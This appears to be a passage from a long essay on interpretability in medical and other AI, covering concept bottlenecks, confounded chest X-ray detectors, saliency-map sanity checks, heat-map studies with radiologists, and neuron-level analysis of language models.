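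Keeping the unnamed information separate is at least more honest than hiding it in the score for a bone spur. Because the model's last stage is a weighted sum, its software could show users how much of each prediction came from named attributes and how much did not. However, Koh and colleagues point out that the unnamed part may contain its own version of a named finding, in which case correcting the named score doesn't fully correct the model.

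Radiologists' grades account for only 9% of the racial disparities in how much knee pain patients report. A network trained to predict pain directly from knee X-rays accounts for 43%, so the images contain signs of pain that the standard grades leave out. A concept bottleneck model trained to predict pain from the ten findings would have to either ignore those signs or encode them in its scores for other findings. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating such leakage as a hint that the list of concepts needs revision, and asking experts what is missing. That could work for cysts, which radiologists already know how to recognise, but for the signs of pain, researchers would first have to find out which features of the X-rays the network uses.

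## Reading chest X-rays: explanations added to a black box

Radiologists must label the findings in thousands of X-rays before a concept bottleneck model can be trained. Developers of medical image networks more often train an ordinary network to predict the diagnosis directly, then explain its predictions with a saliency map, also called a heat map. The philosopher Grote (2023) observes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that few papers on medical images omit these maps. Researchers disagree about whether the maps help anyone understand a network, and about whether doctors need to understand it.

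### A detector that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on X-rays of new patients from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

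Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would therefore have had an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested their network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. This suggested that the network got much of its high score by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

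To check, they built training sets of 20,000 patients in which 5% had pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more an X-ray's origin revealed about pneumonia, the better the network did at the hospitals it knew and the worse it did elsewhere.

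Zech and colleagues also trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. Heat maps of this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The token was not essential, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in the maps' grid were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

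Another network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The researchers found out why only by looking through the images themselves. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, an essay by one of the researchers, shows heat maps for a network trained on NIH X-rays. Some of the images have the word PORTABLE printed on them because they were taken with a portable machine, which staff bring to patients too ill to go to the X-ray room. The word raised the network's estimate of the risk of disease. In one X-ray, the suspicious part of the lung lowered the predicted risk of pneumonia, but the network still ranked the patient's risk above that of 88% of the others, largely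 because of the edges of the image.

Rudin says that the problem "would never have gone unnoticed" with an interpretable model, or even a black box with an explanation. Heat maps did reveal the printed word, but they did not show how much of the network's accuracy depended on recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues learned that from the tests in Indiana and the experiment with pneumonia rates, neither of which required looking inside the network.

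### Computing a saliency map

The simplest saliency map is a gradient:

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x.

Here x is the list of pixel values and S is the network's score for one possible answer, such as pneumonia. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening one pixel by one unit would raise the score by 0.02, and brightening another by one unit would raise it by 0.001, the first pixel's value on the map is 20 times as high.

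For a linear model with two inputs, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the two weights, so the map reveals almost the whole model. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image and describes only how very small changes to that image would affect the score. It can also be close to zero for an important pixel. For example, if the word PORTABLE has already raised the score as far as it can, making the letters slightly brighter won't change the score. A method called integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

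Other methods produce coarser maps. Zech and colleagues used the last layers of their network, which produce a 7-by-7 grid of features like ProtoPNet's. The score of the region in row i and column j is

Yᵢⱼ = Σ Bₖ Xₖᵢⱼ + B₀,

where Xₖᵢⱼ is the strength of feature k in that region and Bₖ is the weight that the network gives the feature. For the maps in the essay, the researcher converted each region's score into a probability of disease and took the logarithm of its ratio to the average probability. With an average of 1.2%, a region that suggests 2.4% gets ln 2, or about 0.69, and a region that suggests 0.6% gets −0.69. The map shows these values as colours. Each region's features also draw on the pixels around it, so the coloured area is often wider than the finding. Grad-CAM, another common method, works on the same kind of grid but uses gradients to decide how much each feature counts.

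### Where, but not what

Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network relies on but not how the network uses it. Her example is a photograph of a dog with one map for the answer "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute". The two maps are nearly identical, so the map meant to explain the husky answer would explain the flute answer equally well. She adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

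*Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* describes a similar case. For one woman with breast cancer, the saliency map highlighted an area that overlapped the tumour, but the program gave a cancer score of only 0.087. About 63% of the radiologists in the study identified the cancer. A doctor who saw only the map might have thought the program had found the cancer too.

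The objection is weaker when a heat map highlights something the network shouldn't use at all, such as the word PORTABLE, because we can recognise that mistake without knowing how the network uses the word. Innovations Report's *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* describes a network for detecting abnormalities in X-rays of limbs. Its heat maps often emphasised the labels that technologists add to show the side of the body or their own initials. When the researchers covered the labels, the maps shifted to the bones and the AUC rose from 0.844 to 0.857. As Rudin would predict, the researchers could not determine which aspect of the labels had caused the problem, but they could fix it without knowing.

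Clues spread across an image are harder to catch. Most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so a map that highlights the lungs could mean that the network has found pneumonia or recognised the scanner. Grote concludes that saliency maps can reveal glaring errors but give little idea of how a network works as a whole, because they are coarse and each one covers a single image.

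### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Rudin's objection assumes that the map at least shows correctly which parts of the X-ray the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether maps depend on the network at all.

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change. In the second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. They illustrate this with the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. The network could memorise the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If its maps resemble those of a properly trained network, they can't be showing the relationship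 between images and labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. A neat outline around a lung is therefore not evidence that the network used the lung to make its prediction.

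With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against it. Someone comparing the two pictures by eye could easily miss the difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges part of this result with tests on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the relevant object and produced visibly different maps for a random network. When a photograph contains only a bird, trained and untrained networks may both give maps that resemble the bird, because there is little else to outline. A method's failure may therefore depend as much on the test images as on the method.

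Passing the sanity checks is also only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the network and still be wrong about it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges that nobody knows what the correct map would look like. Adebayo and three colleagues later warned that post-hoc explanations may not reveal misleading clues unless someone already suspects them. This weakens Rudin's remark that even an explained black box would have exposed the problem in Zech's X-rays.

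### The medical critics and a defence

In 2021, two groups raised these doubts in medical journals and in *Science*. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises their arguments and then responds to them. Boris Babic and his co-authors called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they give doctors a plausible story instead of showing how the network actually reached its answer. Marzyeh Ghassemi and her co-authors pointed out that even a correct account of why a network gave an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), they also worried about confirmation bias. For example, a doctor who sees a bright patch over the lung may assume that the network based its answer on the same thing she noticed.

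Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a network's reasoning. They argue that approximations can still help doctors predict what a model will do, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions. Human experts also explain their decisions after the fact, as Lipton noted, yet hospitals rely on those explanations. Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

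Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Doctors who can do this understand part of what causes the output, even if they can't follow the calculation. Hatherley and colleagues also quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who compares explanations with the idealised models that scientists use. A physicist can use a model without friction to learn how a ball rolls down a slope, although every real slope has some friction.

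The physicist, however, knows that friction is missing and roughly how much it matters, whereas a doctor looking at a heat map usually has no such estimate. Oh's version of the defence addresses this by requiring researchers to acknowledge the limits of explanations and test what they suggest. His example is a network that detected type 2 diabetes in slices of pancreas. Post-hoc explanations suggested that fat cells lay unusually close to the clusters of cells that make insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and confirmed the pattern statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass, so the finding no longer depended on whether the explanation had described the network correctly.

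Oh is writing about scientific discovery, and a doctor with a patient waiting can't run a study to check each heat map. But developers can test a type of heat map in advance, as the researchers did when they covered the labels on limb X-rays. Oh acknowledges that he has not turned his requirement into a measurable standard, so developers can't use it to determine how much testing is enough.

Oh also argues that an inherently interpretable model is an approximation too, since it simplifies the world as an explanation simplifies a black box. The comparison is fair, but errors in the explanation are harder to find. Testing a simple model against patients' diagnoses will show how many it gets wrong. A post-hoc explanation adds a second possible error because it may misdescribe the model, and there is usually no record of how the model actually reached its predictions to check the explanation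 against.

For justification, Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining heat maps with "institutional explanations", which cover who built a system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. They would add facts about the system's reliability and known weaknesses. Most of the justification seems to come from these facts, which a doctor could have without a heat map. They also argue that a good justification need not match the real reason for a decision. A manager who turns down a proposal for lack of money may have a sound justification even if her real motive is to protect her job. They concede that such a reason can't guide action, because finding the money would not change her mind. An unfaithful heat map can't guide action either, and neither could the bank's rule about debt when its model relied on credit cards.

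### Radiologists with and without heat maps

Hatherley and colleagues' main evidence for better decisions is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 113 American radiologists each judged online whether the same 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. All the radiologists saw a program's score from 0 to 100 for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the regions that had affected the score. Since both groups saw the same scores, any difference between them beyond chance should be due to the maps.

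| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Program's correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Program's wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a radiologist's accuracy on X-rays with lesions and accuracy on X-rays without them. It rose by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3) in the published version by Senoner and colleagues.

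The radiologists with heat maps found no more lesions than the others, although Hatherley and colleagues describe the result as a gain in identifying lung lesions. The whole gain came from X-rays without lesions, where the share of correct judgements must have risen from about 68% to about 77%. That gain is still useful, because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan.

Hatherley and colleagues also quote the study as finding that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule the program when it was wrong. That was true in a separate experiment with 48 Siemens factory workers who inspected circuit boards. They overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions with heat maps and 86.4% without. Radiologists, however, overruled fewer wrong predictions with heat maps than without. Their result could easily be due to chance, because the program's accuracy figures imply that it was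 wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, but it doesn't support the claim that heat maps help radiologists catch a program's mistakes.

The two tasks may explain the difference. The workers' maps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, and the workers could compare those places with a picture of a faultless board. The radiologists had no image of the same patient without the suspected lesion, so a highlighted spot was harder to check.

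### When an explanation persuades too well

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge several studies that point the other way. Mor Vered and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce, and sometimes increased, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for other evidence. In a study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, people reported similar trust whether an explanation was genuine or contained no information. Sérgio Jesus and colleagues found that people sometimes performed worse with explanations than without. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, found that explanations reduce over-reliance in some conditions.

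Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe how over-reliance can arise. A doctor may accept a wrong answer because the explanation fits what she already believes about a disease, even though the model works differently. This is most likely with explanations that look medically sensible, which are also the ones developers would most want to show.

Doctors can rely too much on a program even when it doesn't explain its output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced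 radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions came without heat maps, so the experiment can't show whether a map would have helped the radiologists notice the errors or made them even more trusting.

Doctors can agree with a program's wrong suggestion without over-relying on it, because both can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a study that accounted for this by including doctors who could not see the program's suggestions. When the program was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time, which might have looked entirely like over-reliance without the comparison group. Doctors who could not see the suggestion gave that diagnosis 40.4% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

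Other recent studies of doctors rarely isolate the effect of an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that 76 of 87 comparisons favoured people working with AI over people working alone, but that explanations had good and bad effects. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they had already read the same scans once without the maps, so some of the improvement may come from reading them twice.

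The doctors in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* also read each image twice, and had to record their own diagnosis before they saw the heat map. Hatherley and colleagues recommend this order as a safeguard against over-reliance, since it makes doctors think before they see the software's diagnosis. But a comparison with unaided reading can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of that diagnosis. Separating them requires a third condition in which doctors see the software's diagnosis without the map, as half of Senoner and colleagues' radiologists did.

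### Reliability without understanding

Some philosophers think that doctors can do without explanations if a system has proved reliable. Grote discusses two versions of this view. Alex John London points out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. He would judge medical AI in the same way, preferably by randomised trials that measure patients' health. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma base trust on a wider set of evidence, including validation, robustness checks, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

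Zech's detector partly supports this view, because a test in Indiana revealed its weakness without anyone having to explain its predictions. But that test would probably not have caught the network's use of the word PORTABLE. Hospitals everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, so the word should predict disease in Indiana too. Zech and colleagues warn of a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. As in the asthma error, a network could learn from the effect of treatment, in this case the tube visible in the image. It could then score well at every hospital but miss the untreated patients who arrive in an emergency department.

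A trial in emergency departments would reveal the failure, but possibly only after the network had missed some patients. If a heat map highlighted the tube, developers could notice the problem before the trial and test the network on patients without tubes. Reliability tests depend on choosing the right patients, and even an imperfect explanation can help developers choose them.

Published accuracy figures can't replace such tests. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) notes that many X-ray models with a reported accuracy above 99% proved unusable in clinics. A possible reason is that images of the same patient appeared in both the training and validation data, so the models could do well by recognising patients.

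Grote praises London for insisting that benefits to patients matter more than test scores, but doubts the comparison with drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, its results usually apply elsewhere, whereas an image network may fail at another hospital in the same city. One network for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Grote finds Durán and Jongsma's conditions sensible but too vague. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a very poor one would qualify.

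His other objection is that the doctor has little to do but defer to a system if its good record is the only reason to trust it. She can't tell from its average accuracy whether it is right about the patient in front of her. Grote thinks she needs to know when to override it and must be able to discuss the decision with the patient.

He therefore favours networks with interpretable parts, such as a prototype model for mammograms by a group that included Rudin. Training penalised it for using irrelevant parts of the image. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared. He also asks whether it matters if developers build such a map into a network's last layers or add it afterwards, since the boundary between the two is blurry. Altering the rest of the image, as in the background test for bird prototypes, is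 one way to find out, and it works for either design.

Doctors can sometimes contest a program's advice without an explanation of it. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* describes radiologists who used a program to look for fractures in children with brittle bones. In 86 cases, at least five of the radiologists disagreed with the program, and they were right in 76. In most of those 76, the program had missed a fracture, so a heat map might have had nothing to highlight. The radiologists could overrule the program because they could read the X-rays themselves, though a doctor working alone would not have four colleagues to confirm her reading. Other programs use health records to predict whether a patient's kidneys will fail within the next two days. A doctor who doubts one of those predictions can't check it by looking at an image, so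 she depends much more on knowing which facts the program used.

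## Neural networks analysed after training

A heat map can highlight the tube in a patient's chest, but it doesn't show how the network used that part of the X-ray. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal parts. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude language models, described the aim as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, then working out how they interact.

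This research doesn't fit neatly under either inherently interpretable models or post-hoc explanations. The network isn't inherently interpretable, because nobody constrained its form to make it readable. The analysis takes place after training, as with LIME or a heat map, but it describes steps in the network's computation, whereas LIME approximates the network's outputs and a heat map marks parts of its input.

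### Why one neuron seemed to mean several things

A neuron is a small unit of calculation in a network. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when this number is far from zero. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers know this arithmetic exactly but don't know why it produces the behaviour they see.

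One approach is to describe each neuron by the inputs that make it fire. Some neurons are hard to describe this way because they respond to unrelated inputs. In Inception v1, an early image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. Suppose a network has four neurons and represents each concept by firing two of them. There are six possible pairs, so it can represent six concepts. If neurons 1 and 2 represent a cat and neurons 1 and 3 represent a car, then neuron 1 fires for both, and anyone who studies it alone will find two unrelated meanings. The scheme works only if few concepts appear at once. If all four neurons fire, the concepts present could be those for pairs 1–2 and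 3–4, or those for pairs 1–3 and 2–4.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of features, f, and then rebuilds x from f. Training minimises the average of

‖x − D f‖²,

the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, while allowing only a few features to be active at a time. D stores the pattern of activations that belongs to each feature. In the example, the autoencoder could learn six features, one for each pair, and rebuild the activations for a cat using the cat feature alone. Without the limit on active features, it could copy the four neurons and separate nothing. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

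In 2024 Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and found features for famous people, countries and cities. Some of the more abstract features both responded to a behaviour and caused it.

Rudin's objection to second models applies here in a weaker form. The autoencoder imitates the network's internal state, so it is less likely than a one-line loan rule to give the right answer for the wrong reasons. But it never reconstructs that state perfectly, and the part it misses remains unlabelled.

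### The case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped to find. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they have too few neurons, smaller networks should do it more. Cammarata trained versions of an improved Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had coarser neurons instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has several for different kinds. He attributed the original network's confusing last layer to design faults. After ordinary improvements to the network that left its size and training data unchanged, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

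*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports Cammarata's view that the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. On this view, the neuron detects a single feature, but one that nobody looking for names of objects would have thought of.

Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and he judged the two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

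The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate and depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth from one use into related ones recursive generalization, but someone else might count two jobs. Neurons also respond weakly to other related subjects, so the figure changes with the activation cut-off. Judging the poles separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two clean poles.

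Several researchers were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't necessarily conflict, because people could know what most neurons do without knowing how those neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much these combinations matter is an open question.

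Superposition may also occur in the residual stream, the running total to which a language model's neurons add their results and which later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there, where there is more need to save space, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If so, even readable neurons would pass information through a shared channel that is hard to read.

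### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied another open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each word through only some of its groups of neurons. For each word, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The neurons they could ignore differed from word to word, so this doesn't mean that 92.2% of the model could be deleted.

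They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A separate model used the description to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
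- A model used the description to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron also fired for Utah. The replacement test is more demanding. It resembles Selbæk and Hammer's attempt to rebuild black boxes from their explanations, but it rebuilds only one internal part. Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, but they acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. The descriptions are also less precise for weaker activations.

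In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic studied what a neuron does instead of what makes it fire. Each neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to find the concepts these lists represent. Like the simplest saliency maps, the J-lens uses gradients, but it averages them over many positions in text. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

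One example is a neuron that fires for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Whether the neuron has one meaning therefore depends on whether the researcher examines its inputs or its outputs, and on whether the two Johns count as one concept.

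The 1% figure applies only to concepts the J-lens can detect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text are noisy enough to corrupt the J-lens's average, and they propose an improved version that mostly discards those positions. Facts are also spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. A neuron's description may therefore be correct even if switching that neuron off has no effect, because other neurons can perform the same function.

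### Features found and features trained in

If neurons are this readable, a separate autoencoder may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse as an autoencoder's features, and traced which neurons cause a given behaviour. Two image projects show what researchers gain and lose by using features instead.

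*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on two existing image networks, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. BiomedParse was built for medical images, and DINOv3 for images in general. Each network summarises an image as a list of more than a thousand numbers, which the autoencoder replaces with a few active features.

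With only ten features, simple classifiers recognised anatomy with an AUC of about 0.80, or 87.8% of BiomedParse's full AUC of 0.907. That percentage is misleading because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would already score 55%. A comparison with an untrained version of BiomedParse is more informative. The autoencoder could rebuild the untrained network's internal values almost as well, but the untrained network's AUC was at most 0.651, so accurate rebuilding doesn't show that the features mean anything.

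Wesp and colleagues had a language model that can read images name each feature from some of the scans that activated it. A second copy of the model then had to pick the right description from five. Among the 100 features of each network that scored highest for coherence, it succeeded for 83 from DINOv3 and 70 from BiomedParse, where guessing would get 20. No radiologist checked the names, which cover the type of scan, the viewing angle, the part of the body and the patient's age or sex. The data excluded diseased patients, so the study can't show whether the method would find anything like a bone spur.

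The analyst's settings also affect how readable the features are. Across 32 combinations of list length and sparsity, Wesp and colleagues found that the coherence score for BiomedParse ranged from 0.036 to 0.394. For DINOv3, the most coherent setting ranked only eleventh for preserving performance. The analyst doesn't choose such settings when examining neurons, because they are already part of the network.

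Sparse CLIP builds the features in during training instead. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, made two changes to CLIP, the network that matches images with text. They lengthened its final list of numbers 72-fold, to 55,296, and turned every negative number into zero. Ordinary training then left only about 0.66% of the list active for a typical image. These are the average results of two versions trained on the same 2.2 billion pairs of images and text:

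| Task | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Telling similar categories apart | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% |

Sparsity did not lower classification accuracy but made the network somewhat worse at matching images to captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse network focuses on the main subject of an image, whereas captions often mention several subjects. By comparison, an autoencoder added to a smaller CLIP network after training lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

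Qin and colleagues also report that Sparse CLIP's features are more interpretable than those of two autoencoders. They measured how closely images that activate the same feature resemble each other, and the sparser of their two models scored 0.559, against about 0.52 for the autoencoders. They call this measure Clarity, but it differs from Panousis and Marcos's measure of the same name. The gap is small, and at least one autoencoder came from a different network. The measure doesn't show what a feature has learned, such as whether it detects polar bears or the snow around them.

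The main advantage of trained-in features is that the network uses them directly, so there is no reconstruction error. But using them requires retraining the network, and only its last list of numbers becomes sparse. The layers that produce the list are as opaque as the first stage of the knee model. Training for readability can also make other features harder to find. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a change to language models that raised the share of neurons people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, possibly in this way.

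### Meaningful parts in an enormous whole

None of these networks is simulatable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026), a new pseudonymous group, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to work through one token in the largest model, even if the neurons had better names.

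A description that covers most of a neuron's strong activations brings a network closer to being decomposable, because it gives a meaning to a step inside the network, which neither a heat map nor a SHAP value does. It still falls short of Lipton's definition, which requires a meaning for every input, parameter and calculation, as in an additive model.

Researchers can also test such a description by changing the part it describes. If a neuron in a bank's network seems to count open credit cards, analysts can switch it off and check whether predictions change only for applicants with many cards. With a saliency map, they could alter the highlighted input but not the step that used it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that increasing the effect of chosen neurons steers a language model's behaviour about as well as methods that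 require training.

A successful change doesn't prove that a description is complete. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a list of numbers that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of lists that each steered the model towards one task on their own, but towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt didn't test individual neurons, but his result is a reason to test them at several strengths and in combination. The bank's analysts might learn what happens when the credit-card neuron is off and still be wrong about what it does when it fires weakly alongside a hundred others.

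How the parts combine is still mostly unexplained, and some leading laboratories no longer make a complete explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of current safety work, so the shift isn't evidence that a full explanation is impossible.

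### Rudin's standard

A network analysed in this way would probably not meet Rudin's standard for high-stakes decisions, because she asks developers to constrain the model's form from the start. Nobody constrained Qwen's neurons to be readable, and a description that repairs 73% of the damage is wrong about the rest. These gaps are also hard to justify for predicting rearrest or credit risk, where a rule list or a scorecard predicts about as well.

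Rudin's position is harder to apply to images. She counts ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable, although its features have no names and can respond to traces of image compression. If every neuron in a network had a tested description, people could follow steps that ProtoPNet leaves opaque, even if the network's developers had never planned for anyone to read it. If models are constrained so that people can check their actual computation, it shouldn't matter whether the readable parts came from a constraint or from ordinary training.

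No medical network has yet reached that point. Developers of a detector for collapsed lungs might find a neuron that responds to chest tubes, switch it off and count how many diagnoses change. They would know roughly how much the detector relied on that neuron, and could test the detector on untreated patients before any hospital used it. A doctor looking at one patient's score would still not know what the other neurons had contributed to it.

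## Attempts at one definition for every model

A three-rule list, a sum of 56 curves and a neuron with a tested description can each count as interpretable, but a definition that fits one often excludes another. Rudin concludes that no all-purpose definition is possible, though other researchers have tried to write one.

### Two routes to the same answer

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) propose a definition they call inference equivariance. Under it, a model is interpretable to a user if two ways of getting from a case to a conclusion always agree. One is to run the model and translate its output into the user's terms. The other is to translate the facts of the case into those terms and let the user work out the conclusion.

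They draw this as a square. An arrow along the top, m, stands for the model and runs from its inputs to its output. An arrow along the bottom, h, stands for the user's reasoning and runs from the same inputs to the same output in the user's words. The translation, τ, runs down both sides. In symbols, the definition requires that

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Suppose a judge has memorised the three-rule list for rearrest. The court's software stores a defendant as (21, 1, 2), and the list returns 1, which translates as "will be rearrested". If the input is translated first, the three numbers become "a man of 21 with two prior offences". The judge applies the second rule to that description and also predicts rearrest.

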